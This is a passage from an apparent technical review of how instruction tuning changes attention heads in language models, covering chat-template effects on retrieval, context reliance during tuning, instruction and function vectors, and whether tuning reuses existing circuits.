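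These experiments support a causal link between attention to the instruction and compliance, but the IFEval results come only from tuned models. The experiments don't show that instruction tuning itself works by raising this attention. To show that, researchers would have to transfer attention patterns between a base model and its tuned version.

### Changing what the heads move instead

A model can depend more on an instruction without any direct change to its attention weights. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, tested prompts in which the system message, which a developer writes and intends to take priority, conflicts with the user's message. For example, one asks for an answer in English and the other in French. Without intervention, three tuned Llama and Qwen models followed the system message in 4% to 18% of cases. Adding "You must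 always follow this constraint" raised this to between 9% and 32%.

The V-Steer method estimates how much each message contributes to the first response token through each head. In heads where the user's message contributes more than the system message, it enlarges the system message's value vectors and shrinks the user message's. The models then followed the system message in 70% to 92% of cases. Enlarging a token's value vector has the same immediate effect on a head's output as raising its attention weight, except that it doesn't reduce the other tokens' weights.

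V-Steer strengthens whichever instruction the researchers choose. In another test, the user's message contained two conflicting requirements, one attributed to a person with authority, such as a chief executive, and one to someone with less, such as an intern. Llama-3.1-8B followed the higher-ranking person in 42% of cases. When Zeng and colleagues used V-Steer to strengthen the lower-ranking person's requirement, the figure fell to 15%.

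## What does the chat template do to attention on the user's text?

When a chat template marks a message as the user's, tuned models often find facts in it less reliably, and at least one attention head in each model attends to it less. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, found both effects in popular open models. Removing the template restored most of the lost accuracy, so tuning had not destroyed the ability to find these facts. The evidence that lower attention causes the errors is weak, but there is better evidence that the choice of training examples determines how much a tuned model attends to the context.

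### Finding one sentence in a long text

In the retrieval test, a model must answer a question about one sentence, such as advice to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, hidden in a long, unrelated text. Wang and colleagues ran 400 tests per model, combining 20 text lengths with 20 positions for the sentence. Recall is the share of expected keywords that appear in the model's answer. The task suits comparison with base models because it requires little skill at following instructions. The researchers also wrote the opening words of the answer for every model to make the comparison fairer.

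The experiment covered eight models from five families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Each tuned model ran with and without its own chat template. With the template, recall was lower in all eight, by 0.2 to 14.6 percentage points, and six did worse than their base models. The largest drop was from 99.3% to 84.7%, in a model whose base version scored 100%. Three models lost less than one point, and the smallest of these losses is within the variation between different wordings of the prompt.

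Wang and colleagues did not run the base models with a template, so they cannot rule out that the markers disrupt any model, tuned or not. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since tuned models have seen the markers throughout their training and should be disturbed least.

Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, report a much larger drop when models answer questions from retrieved Wikipedia documents. On one set of questions, the base version of Llama-2-7B scored 24% to 31%, depending on the number of documents. The chat version scored 16% to 22% without its template and at most 3.4% with it. Part of that drop may come from the 15-token limit on answers. In the paper's example, the model with the template uses several of those tokens on "Based on the provided documents". On a second set of questions, which allowed 50 tokens, the chat version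 still scored 18% to 26% with the template, compared with 33% to 49% without it.

### Attention in one head

To look for a cause, Wang and colleagues measured attention just before the model wrote its first token. They added up the weights on the user's message, and separately those on the opening words of the answer, which the template assigns to the assistant. They left out the template's own tokens and rescaled the other weights to sum to one. This rules out the trivial explanation that the template's tokens take attention from everything else in equal proportion, because that would leave the rescaled shares unchanged.

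When Wang and colleagues applied the template, the user's share of attention fell and the assistant's share rose in all eight models. However, these figures come from a single head in layer 15 for each prompt, and a model such as Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads. The researchers chose the head that gave the most attention to the user's message without the template, reasoning that only a few heads retrieve information from the context.

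Choosing the head this way makes a fall likely even if the layer's overall attention to the user's message doesn't change. Suppose one head gives the message 0.8 of its attention without the template and 0.6 with it, while another goes from 0.6 to 0.8. The first head would be selected, and its share would fall by 0.2, although the average of the two heads stays at 0.7. Choosing the head that scores highest with the template would instead show a rise of 0.2. Reporting every head, or choosing heads by a criterion that doesn't depend on the template, would avoid the problem.

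The measure also combines attention to the hidden sentence with attention to the unrelated text around it, so a head could attend less to the unrelated text and still find the sentence. This may be what happens in Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Both found every hidden sentence in texts of up to 4,000 tokens, even though the measured head gave the user's message less attention with the template. A fall in this head's attention is therefore not enough to cause errors.

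### Steering attention back to the user's message

Wang and colleagues then raised attention to the user's message directly. For a token x that attends to a token y, the new weight is

A′(x, y) = A(x, y) / Z if y belongs to the user's message

A′(x, y) = αA(x, y) / Z otherwise

where α is between 0 and 1, and Z makes the row sum to one again. This is the PASTA method, applied to the user's whole message instead of an instruction.

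They steered one head in each layer of two models. Steering raised Llama-2-13B-Chat's recall from 0.921 to 0.938. Its recall without the template was 0.958, so steering recovered a little less than half of the loss. Llama-2-7B-Chat had little to recover and went from 0.992 to 0.994. The researchers tried six values of α for each model and kept the one that did best on the retrieval test, and this selection could produce a small gain by chance.

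Steering did not help with DROP, a reading test in which the model must sort, count or add up facts from a passage. The larger model's score fell from 46.2 to 45.8, and the smaller one's was almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues accept that attention may not fully explain the models' bias against text marked as the user's.

### Few training examples require the context

The proposed cause is the training data. If a model can already answer a question without the passage that comes with it, training on that example does little to strengthen its attention to the passage. A model trained on many such examples in the chat format may learn to give less weight to any text the format marks as the user's.

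To estimate how common these examples are, Wang and colleagues gave each response Y a score for how much it depends on the user's messages:

s = (1/|Y|) Σ_y max_h Σ_x A_h(y, x)

Here y runs over the tokens of the response, h over the heads of one layer, and x over the tokens of all the user's messages so far. For each response token, the formula takes the head that attends most to the user's messages, then averages over the response. The attention weights come from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that the researchers had tuned on ShareGPT conversations, the kind used for Vicuna.

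A response counted as dependent on the context if its score exceeded 0.6. Only 10% of instructions in ShareGPT met this threshold, compared with 18% and 23% in two other public datasets, UltraChat and WizardLM. The share depends heavily on the threshold. In ShareGPT, it falls from 14% at a threshold of 0.5 to 4% at 0.8.

These figures are also rough because TinyLlama had already been trained on ShareGPT. If such training makes a model attend less to the user's text, the figures would underestimate how many examples require that text. Long responses may also score lower because their later tokens have more of the response itself to attend to. Deleting the context and measuring how much harder the response becomes to predict would be a more direct test.

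### Marking the examples that require it

As a remedy, the researchers added a special token to the end of every instruction above the threshold before tuning, so the model can associate it with close reading. At test time, they added the token to every prompt.

Across three base models and three datasets, recall rose in six of nine cases, stayed at 100% in two and fell slightly in one. The largest gain was for Llama-2-7B tuned on ShareGPT, whose recall rose from 0.34 to 0.70. Its starting score was unusually low, since Meta's own chat version scored 0.83 on the same test. Scores on SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage, rose in all nine cases, by 0.2 to 2.9 points.

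The same Llama-2-7B model's score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to general prompts out of ten, fell from 6.49 to 5.74. MT-Bench scores also fell in two other cases and rose in six. The researchers included the special token in these prompts too, so the score may have fallen because the token was used where close reading isn't needed. A user could leave it out of such prompts. The researchers suggest that when few examples carry the token, the model also learns other habits those examples happen to share.

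An earlier experiment found a similar drawback without any marker. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that further tuning Vicuna-7B on context-dependent examples made its answers more faithful to the text but lowered its scores for following instructions by 37.9%. Shorter answers explain part of the drop, but scores also fell considerably among answers of similar length.

### Tuning with and without context

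Wang and colleagues inferred the role of the training data from models trained mostly by others. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, tested it by tuning two versions of the same base model on the same 29,000 examples, adding relevant passages for only one. They left the passages out of the training objective, so the model learned to use them rather than reproduce them.

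They then gave questions with passages to both versions of Llama-3.1-8B and checked which part of the text each version attended to most as it wrote each token.

| Part with the most attention | Tuned with context | Tuned without context |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 60.6% | 23.6% |
| The model's own response | 31.7% | 51.1% |
| Other text | 7.7% | 25.3% |

This count exaggerates small differences, because a token that gives 41% of its attention to the passages and 40% to the response counts entirely for the passages. But the two versions differ only in their training data, so the data caused the difference between them.

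The version tuned with context also used the passages better. Across three base models, its average accuracy on 11 datasets was 3.8 to 6.3 points higher. The gain was larger when a passage contradicted what the model had learned earlier. On one such test, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 72.3%. When given no passages, the models tuned with context did worse than those tuned without it.

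The passages in this experiment were in the assistant's part of the conversation, just before the sentences they supported, so Wang and colleagues' measure would count attention to them as attention to the assistant. The data can therefore shift attention toward context that the template does not mark as the user's. An earlier version of the work, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), reports that placing the passages on the user's side gave similar or slightly lower accuracy. It also reports that a variant trained to predict the passages as well as the response kept more of its stored knowledge but used passages less well.

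Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, found the same trade-off in newer models. They tuned five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, of which zero, four or all eight concerned the right subject. Training with more relevant documents made a model more accurate when the test documents supported the right answer, but less accurate when there were no documents and more likely to follow documents that supported a wrong answer.

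Models tuned with eight relevant documents gave more attention to documents at test time than models tuned on the questions alone, especially in the middle layers. Like Wang and colleagues, Uzunoglu and colleagues report only the top head in each layer. But they find the top head separately for each model, so the choice of head doesn't favor either model in advance, and the two figures for a layer may come from different heads.

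A further experiment connects this shift to the attention weights. The researchers tuned smaller Qwen3 models with relevant documents, updating either the attention layers or the feed-forward networks. Models with updated attention layers did better with supporting documents, but they were more easily misled and did worse without documents than models with updated feed-forward networks. The location of the update therefore affects how much a model relies on the context. However, updating the attention layers also changes the value and output weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate changes in attention patterns.

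Lee and colleagues found that a roughly equal mix of examples with and without context gave the most balanced single model. It worked better to keep two models and choose between them based on whether the prompt contained context.

### Reliance on the context rises and then falls

A single tuning run can both increase and decrease a model's reliance on the context. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested models repeatedly during tuning with prompts that contradicted what the models had learned before. Some prompts contained biographies with altered facts, some contained passages about fictional world events, and others asked for an unexpected ending to a famous phrase, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

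In one run, the share of cases in which Llama-2-7B answered from the context rose from about 30% before tuning to 60% at its peak, then fell to 35% near the end. The same rise and fall appeared in Llama 2, Pythia and Mistral models and across three instruction datasets. The peak often came well before the model had seen all the training examples once, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks kept improving. Telling the model to prefer the context did not prevent the fall.

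Attention to the context, averaged over all layers of a 7B Llama model, also rose and then fell during tuning on the Alpaca data. Averaging avoids having to select one head, but Goyal and colleagues make no causal claim from the result. In large networks, later tokens already contain information from the context, so the model can also get that information by attending to those tokens.

The timing matters when comparing a base model with its tuned version. In the run above, comparing only the start and the end would show a difference of five points and miss a rise of 30. Two tuned models could also differ only because one team stopped training earlier.

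Relying less on the context isn't always a fault, since the context in these tests is false. Pandere and colleagues, who study the attention heads that determine whether a model uses the prompt or its stored knowledge, found that tuned models in three families accepted brief false statements less often than their base models did. The tuned models still accepted a false claim when a credible passage supported it.

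### Why the direction reverses

Goyal and colleagues first ruled out two simple explanations. One was that the model had learned facts during tuning that contradict the test passages, but reliance on false passages about capitals still fell after they removed the 5% of Alpaca examples that mention countries or capitals. The other was that the dataset contained too few examples with context, but reliance still fell when they kept only those examples, about 30% of the data.

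It almost disappeared when they selected for examples that require the context. For each example with context, they measured how well the model could predict the response without it, and removed the quarter that were easiest to predict. Some of the removed examples ask for facts the model already knows. In others, the model needs the context only for the beginning of the response. For example, when a prompt names a country and asks for its five top scorers, the first player in the response already reveals the country.

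Their theoretical explanation uses a transformer with one layer and one head. Its input has three tokens, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital", and it has to answer "Bangkok". The first token is the context and the second is the subject. At the last token, the scores for possible answers are

z = σ_c v_c + σ_s v_s + σ_r v_r

where each σ is the attention weight on one of the three tokens and each v is what that token contributes to the scores. In a critical example, only the context points to the right answer. In a redundant one, the subject points to it too, and more strongly, because the model memorised the fact before tuning.

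A simplified calculation shows how critical and redundant examples compete. Suppose the head gives weight w to the context and 1 − w to the subject. The probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the weighted sum of their contributions. In the critical example, the context contributes 6 and the subject 0, so z = 6w. In the redundant example, the context contributes 2 and the subject 6, so z = 2w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 4w. Each example's push on w is the slope of the right answer's log-probability with respect to w.

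| Weight on the context | Push from the critical example | Push from the redundant example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +1.39 | −0.02 | +1.37 |
| 0.8 | +0.05 | −0.23 | −0.18 |

At first, the model gets the critical example wrong fairly often, and this error pushes attention toward the context. Once the model handles that example well, the redundant example has the larger remaining error, which the model can reduce by attending to the subject. When a later prompt pairs a familiar subject with a false context, this shift toward the subject makes the memorised answer more likely.

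The two pushes in this calculation balance when the weight w is about 0.64. With small training steps, w would rise to that point and stay there, so a reversal requires a first step large enough to overshoot it. Goyal and colleagues' proof has a similar limit. It shows that a reversal can occur in the first two steps of training, given a suitable step size, frozen value weights, and at least as many critical examples as redundant ones, but a real run has thousands of steps.

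Two further results suggest why the fall might continue. Adding examples that only ask for memorised facts increases the push toward the subject. Also, if the value weights can change, the model begins to memorise the answers to critical examples, which gradually makes those examples redundant.

The theory suggests training on passages that contradict known facts, so that relying on the subject no longer helps. Adding such examples to Alpaca, in an amount equal to 10% of its size, improved results on the altered biographies but not on the famous phrases, and SQuAD accuracy dropped from 76% to 62%. Updating only the query and key weights, which keeps the value weights from storing new facts, helped with the fictional events but not with the biographies or phrases. It could also lower scores on ordinary benchmarks.

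## How does an instruction verb in the prompt reach the answer?

Partway through the network, information about the task moves from the words of the instruction and collects at later tokens, such as the punctuation mark that ends the instruction. Attention heads then pass it to the parts of the model that produce the answer. Base models already have much of this mechanism, and tuning seems mainly to strengthen it. However, the signal that researchers find usually represents the whole task, such as "French" or "opposite", and they have hardly tested what the verb itself contributes.

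### From the instruction to the end of the prompt

Researchers mainly trace this route with activation patching, which replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another run to see whether the answer changes. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, used pairs of prompts that differ in one keyword. For example, both prompts list "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", but one requests the value of "glyph" and the other the value of "fruit". Copying the representation of "fruit" into the "glyph" run often changes the answer to "orange", but only in the earlier layers. Beyond a certain layer, which varies between models and tasks, the swap has almost no effect because later tokens already carry the relevant information from the keyword.

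In Llama 3.1 8B, the last token of the prompt begins to affect the answer shortly after that layer. Patching it alone changes fewer answers than patching the keyword at earlier layers, so other tokens probably carry part of the signal. The study covers only tuned Llama models. As a control, Pola and Balasubramanian patched words from the text before the instruction and found no effect, but this result is uninformative because the model processes those words identically in both runs.

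Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied the model's representation at the punctuation mark that ends the instruction, which they call an instruction vector. They gave OLMo-2 models an instruction such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym", followed by an adjective, and stored the representation at the full stop. They then ran the adjective with a meaningless token in place of the instruction, and replaced that token's representation in one or two layers with the stored one. The correct answer moved up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Since a token can draw only on what precedes it, the model must have formed this summary of the task before it processed the adjective.

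The effect appeared in base models, instruction-tuned models and models with further preference training. A linear classifier could also identify the task the instruction described from the vector, with over 98% accuracy even in base models. These results agree with Hewitt and colleagues' tests of behavior.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also report that patching two layers together helps more than the sum of their separate effects. The significance test behind this claim seems to contain an error. For each of 100 prompts, they recorded 1 if the combined effect was at least as large as the sum and 0 otherwise. The published statistics match a test that compared the average with 50 instead of 0.5, and any set of ones and zeros would look overwhelmingly significant against 50. In one of their examples, which patches layers 3 and 7 on a task about whether an animal can fly, the printed figures for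 the instruction-tuned 1B model imply that the combined effect was at least as large as the sum for only 39 of the 100 prompts.

To find out how the model uses the vector, they traced the strongest paths in the 1B models from the end of the instruction to the answer. The paths ran through nearly the same early-layer heads across tasks, but the later-layer heads varied by task. They conclude that the vector determines which later heads take part, and that a model acquires this ability only through instruction tuning. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own illustration of the pattern, which appears to come from the base model.

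### Heads whose output names the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, identified heads whose output can be read as a description of the task. They take the vector o that a head adds to the running representation at the last token, and score every word w in the vocabulary as

score(w) = o · u_w

where u_w is the vector the model uses to predict that word. This treats the head's output as if it were the model's final vector. Unlike Wu and colleagues' word pairs, the result shows what a head moves on an actual prompt.

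In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the top words for head 25 of layer 16 include "cities" when the prompt is "The capital city of Japan is". When the prompt asks which company makes a product, the same head produces "companies". For antonyms, other heads produce "opposite" and "reverse". Yang and colleagues call these heads "lexical task heads".

To select lexical task heads, the researchers wrote a list of descriptive words for each of 17 tasks. A head qualifies for a task if at least one of its top ten words is on the task's list for at least 10% of the prompts. A head could qualify just by copying "city" from the question, but copying doesn't explain every case, because Head 25 also produces "cities" after "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which contains no word for a city. On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt used an instruction or examples.

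The researchers then tested whether these heads affect the answer. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, so that the average would represent the task rather than any one answer. They then scaled up this average and inserted it into the model as it processed a bare prompt such as "Japan:". This recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

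Inserting the lexical task heads' outputs into prompts that had failed also corrected some of the answers. As the researchers increased the strength of the inserted outputs, more retrieval heads, whose decoded output is the answer itself, produced the right answer. This suggests that the lexical task heads influence the response through the retrieval heads.

The scaling makes it hard to judge how much the heads contribute in ordinary use. In a programming test, amplifying the "Python" heads by a moderate factor made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time. In the printed example, with a factor of 6, the Python code appears as comments inside a JavaScript function. With a factor of 10, the model just repeats "Python".

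### Lexical task heads before and after tuning

Yang and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. All three base models have lexical task heads, though fewer than the tuned models for most tasks. The heads are mostly in the same places in both versions, and amplifying them in the base models repairs failed prompts about as well as it does in the tuned models.

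The difference in the number of heads may overstate what tuning adds. A head that names the task on 9% of prompts before tuning and 11% afterwards crosses the threshold and counts as new, although it has barely changed. Comparing how often each head names the task before and after tuning, without a threshold, would show whether tuning adds heads or slightly strengthens existing ones.

The intervention has the opposite problem, because it could hide a real difference in strength. If a tuned head's output is twice as strong as its base version's, doubling the base head's output would remove the difference the researchers want to measure. Strength seems to matter, since in the tuned Llama model, prompts that led to correct answers generally activated more lexical task heads, and more strongly, than prompts that failed. The comparison therefore shows that base heads can carry the task when amplified,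 but not that they do so as well as tuned heads on an ordinary prompt.

### Function vectors from instructions and examples

A function vector is a compact internal signal that makes a model perform a task when the prompt does not state it. Earlier researchers extracted such vectors from prompts with examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the method to instructions:

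1. Run prompts that contain the instruction and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Replace the instruction with uninformative text, such as a passage from Wikipedia, random tokens or an instruction for another task.
3. Insert each head's average output into these runs, one head at a time, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Add up the average outputs of the 20 heads with the largest effects. The sum is the function vector.

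The model then received a query without any instruction, and the vector was added to its running representation a third of the way through the layers. In the best models, accuracy across about 50 simple tasks rose from below 20% to above 50%.

Instructions and examples mostly led to different heads. In both the base and tuned versions, the two top-20 sets shared only four heads in Llama-3.1-8B and seven in Llama-3.2-3B. That is still far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average.

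This overlap is lower than the 73% that Yang and colleagues found, perhaps because the two groups selected heads differently. Davidson and colleagues chose the heads with the largest effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues chose those whose output names the task. When Yang and colleagues compared their heads with function vector heads in the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, they found few in common. The model therefore seems to represent a task in more than one way, and only some of these representations are common to instructions and examples.

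The signals may also form at different times. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors from examples in Qwen3 models work mainly at the colon just before an answer. Bigoulaeva and colleagues' instruction vectors exist before the model reaches the query.

Tuning made function vectors from instructions considerably more effective. In OLMo-2 7B, instruction tuning and preference training each produced a clear improvement, while the final reinforcement learning stage added little. In the base models, the attention heads that mattered only for instructions were on average several layers deeper than those that mattered only for examples. After tuning, the two groups were at almost the same depth. The instruction heads had smaller individual effects, however, so their ranking is probably less reliable.

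A vector from a tuned model can also steer its base model. In three base models, this raised accuracy almost to the tuned model's level, while the Llama-3.2 models did not improve or did slightly worse. At least some base models can thus act on the signal once they have it, but cannot produce an equally effective one from an instruction. Part of the gap for base Llama-3.1-8B may simply come from adding the vector a third of the way through its layers, which works poorly in that model. The overall pattern remained when the researchers chose the best layer for each model.

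### A small worked case: "rephrase"

In an exploratory exercise, a single researcher followed one request through Llama-3.1-8B and its tuned version. The prompt asked for a rephrasing of all the adjectives in "The quick fox jumps over the dog" and began the answer with "The". The next word should be a synonym such as "swift", not "quick". The researcher measured the difference between the two words' logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities:

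D = logit("swift") − logit("quick")

D was 7.37 in the tuned model and −1.02 in the base model. The ratio of two probabilities is e to the power of their logit difference, so "swift" was about 1,600 times as likely as "quick" in the tuned model, while "quick" was almost three times as likely as "swift" in the base model.

The researcher then patched the output of one head at a time from the tuned model into the base model on the same prompt. The natural measure is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

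share = (D_patched − D_base) / (D_tuned − D_base)

Head 31 of layer 30 closed the largest share of the gap, 20%. That would raise D from −1.02 to about 0.66, enough to make "swift" more likely than "quick". This head appears to lower the probability of words it attends to, which discourages copying. Its attention from the final "The" to "quick" rose from 0.37 in the base model to 0.85 in the tuned one, and its direct contribution to D rose from 2.13 to 5.7. If the contribution had grown in proportion to attention, it would have reached 4.9, so the change in attention could explain most of the increase.

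The next five heads closed much less of the gap. The researcher also measured how much attention they gave from the final "The" to the colon after the instruction.

| Head | Gap closed | Attention to the colon, base | Attention to the colon, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 13, head 23 | 6% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Layer 16, head 29 | 6% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Layer 13, head 15 | 4% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Layer 22, head 30 | 4% | 0.12 | 0.60 |
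| Layer 13, head 22 | 4% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Attention to the colon rose in four of the five heads, and the researcher was unsure why. Bigoulaeva and colleagues' results suggest a possible reason, which is that the colon ends the instruction and may carry a summary of it. These heads could be getting the request from the colon without attending to "Rephrase".

Some heads seem to help through the values they move. For heads 20 to 23 of layer 13, patching only the value vectors and keeping the base model's attention closed about 10% of the gap. Patching any one head's complete output closed less. The researcher tentatively concluded that the base model's attention patterns in these heads suit the task better than the tuned model's. A simpler explanation is that the four heads share one set of value weights, so patching the values can change all four, while patching an output changes only one.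 Patching the outputs of heads 22 and 23 separately closed 4% and 6%, which add up to 10%.

This is one researcher's study of one sentence structure and one next word, and it did not use the chat template the model was tuned with. It also did not compare "Rephrase" with another verb. The largest effect came from a head that suppresses copying, which would help with many requests, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model recognises this one.

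### Patching outputs and patching weights

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to six requirements from IFEval, including writing only in capital letters and avoiding commas. They compared base and tuned Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. To avoid relying on a single next word, they measured how closely the running representation in a middle-to-late layer aligned with an "instruction direction", the average difference between the tuned model's representations with and without the instruction.

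Patching outputs from the tuned model into the base model on the same prompt identified mainly heads in the middle layers. In the capital-letters test on the 3B model, disabling a few of these heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them alone recovered little. The heads seem necessary for passing on the signal from the instruction, but they can't create it by themselves.

A head's output can change because its own weights changed or because its input from earlier layers did. To separate these causes, Sun and colleagues copied a component's weights, instead of its output, from the tuned model into the base model. Individual units in the early feed-forward networks were now the most effective components, and restoring groups of them recovered much more of the performance than restoring the heads. They conclude that tuning stores the ability largely in these units, while the middle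 heads collect and route what the units produce.

Sun and colleagues copied only a head's query and output weights, because several heads share key and value weights in some of these models. The test may therefore underestimate the heads, since it would have missed any improvement that tuning made through their keys or values. They chose the six requirements because the others in IFEval gave directions too weak to use, so the results may not apply to instructions that the model represents less distinctly.

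The important heads in the tuned model attended substantially more to the instruction than the same heads in the base model did. This is more direct evidence about attention than the word pairs, but the early feed-forward networks could have caused the difference without any change in the heads' weights.

### Does the signal depend on the verb?

The experiments support the idea that attention heads carry information about the requested task and that this information affects the answer, but they offer little evidence that instruction verbs are central to it. All four instructions that Bigoulaeva and colleagues wrote for their main comparison use the verb "state", so the model can distinguish "state its antonym" from "state its comparative form" only by the other words. In Pola and Balasubramanian's experiments, the decisive keywords were words such as "fruit", "river" and "first".

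The lexical task heads don't depend on a verb either, since most of them also appear with prompts that contain only examples. For translation into French, Yang and colleagues' list of descriptive words contains only forms of "French", so a head that produced only "translate" would not have qualified. When a prompt requested a Spanish translation, using the noun "translation" rather than the verb, one head produced "translated" and "translator" as well as "Spanish".

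These findings are compatible with the gain for instruction verbs that Wu and colleagues found in the first eight layers. Early heads could help combine a verb with its object into a summary of the request, which later heads use. No experiment has yet connected the two stages. Davidson and colleagues point out that if Wu and colleagues are right, the heads behind instruction function vectors should respond strongly to instruction words, but they did not test this.

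A direct test would be to patch the verb's representation between prompts that differ only in the verb, such as "Translate this email" and "Summarize this email", in both the base and the tuned model. Researchers could also stop selected heads from attending to the verb. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for vision-language models. It sets the chosen attention scores to the lowest possible value before the softmax, selects and tests heads on separate examples, and repeats the intervention on random heads as a control. If tuning makes the verb more important, blocking attention to it should harm the tuned model's answers more than blocking attention to an equally informative noun, and this difference should be smaller in the base model.

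## Does tuning create new attention heads or reuse old ones?

For behaviors that a base model already shows, tuning mostly reuses the same attention heads and strengthens or weakens some of them. The connections between heads seem to change more than the heads themselves. Training on a narrow task that the base model does badly may change more. Researchers have rarely studied behaviors that only tuned models have.

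Tuning can't add a head, because a tuned model has the same architecture as its base. A "new" head is one that contributed little to a behavior before tuning and much more afterwards.

### What reuse and replacement predict

A circuit is a small set of heads and other components that together produce a particular behavior. If tuning replaces a circuit, the most important heads after tuning should be largely different from those before, and disabling the base model's important heads should do little harm to the tuned model. If tuning reuses the circuit, most of the important heads should stay the same and keep their roles, and the base model's circuit should still work inside the tuned model.

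Tuning could also do something in between, such as keep the old heads and start using others, or keep the same heads but change which heads send information to which others. Researchers therefore also compare the connections between components. A connection is important if altering what one component receives from another changes the answer.

Many of these comparisons use the Jaccard index, the same measure of overlap used for the lists of word pairs. Two lists of ten heads score 0.82 if they share nine, 0.67 if they share eight and 0.54 if they share seven.

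### Tracking objects in boxes

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared LLaMA-7B with Vicuna-7B and two LLaMA models tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B. Each prompt contained seven statements such as "The apple is in Box F", followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the".

In LLaMA, they found a circuit of 72 heads, counting a head again if it matters at more than one token. It works in four steps:

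1. At the earlier mention of the box's label, some heads collect information about the surrounding statement.
2. At the label in the unfinished sentence, other heads use this information to detect the position of the right object in the list.
3. A small group of heads moves that position to the last token.
4. Heads in later layers use the position to attend to the object and copy it into the answer.

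The researchers tested whether the tuned models rely on the same heads by running only LLaMA's circuit in each model and replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output.

| Model | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, LLaMA's circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored close to zero, so the old heads still work in the tuned models. Vicuna is the only model here with general instruction tuning, but it is only one point better than LLaMA at this task, so we can learn little from its result about how such tuning changes behavior.

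In the arithmetic models, the old circuit recovers 88% to 89% of the full model's accuracy, but most of that is ability LLaMA had before tuning. Tuning added 16 points of accuracy. The old circuit accounts for only six or seven of them, and the rest depend on other heads.

When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, including 54 of the 72 in LLaMA's circuit. They conclude that tuning adds heads to the circuit, but part of the difference in size comes from their choice to start with 90 candidate heads for LLaMA and 200 for each of the other two models before removing redundant ones. Goat's circuit also scored 77% when they ran it alone in the untuned LLaMA, 11 points more than LLaMA's own circuit, so many of the added heads may already have been useful before tuning.

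The 54 shared heads can suggest either reuse or replacement, depending on the measure. They make up 75% of the 72 heads in LLaMA's circuit, which suggests reuse. The Jaccard index is only 54/193, or 0.28, which suggests replacement. But the tuned model's circuit has 175 heads, so the index could not exceed 0.41 even if that circuit included all 72 of LLaMA's.

In another test, Prakash and colleagues took the outputs of the object-fetching heads in the arithmetic-tuned models and copied them into LLaMA. This raised LLaMA's accuracy to the tuned models' level, which shows that LLaMA can still use the tuned heads' outputs. The test does not show that tuning improved those heads, because their input may have changed too.

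### Heads that copy from a long text

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied the attention heads that find a sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. A head counts as copying a word of the hidden sentence if it gives that word its largest attention weight just as the model writes the word. The head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence it copies, averaged over about 600 tests per model. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1.

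Attention head scores in a base model and its variants had a correlation above 0.8, compared with below 0.1 between model families. The variants included chat versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5-14B and models trained further on long texts. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads cut performance on the test to less than half in every model, while disabling 50 random heads had a much smaller effect.

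The low correlation between families is useful mainly as a baseline, since the order of heads in a layer is arbitrary. The high correlation within families is good evidence that the same heads do the copying before and after tuning. It doesn't show whether they copy as much as before, because halving every score would leave the correlation unchanged. The result fits the finding that removing the chat template restores most of the recall that tuned models lose.

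### Prompts that contradict stored facts

A stronger test of reuse needs a behavior that tuning changes substantially. Pandere and colleagues studied one such behavior using prompts like "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of", where the model can either repeat the false claim or answer from what it learned in training. They compared base and tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B on 764 to 870 such prompts, mostly about athletes. Both versions received the same tokens, without a chat template.

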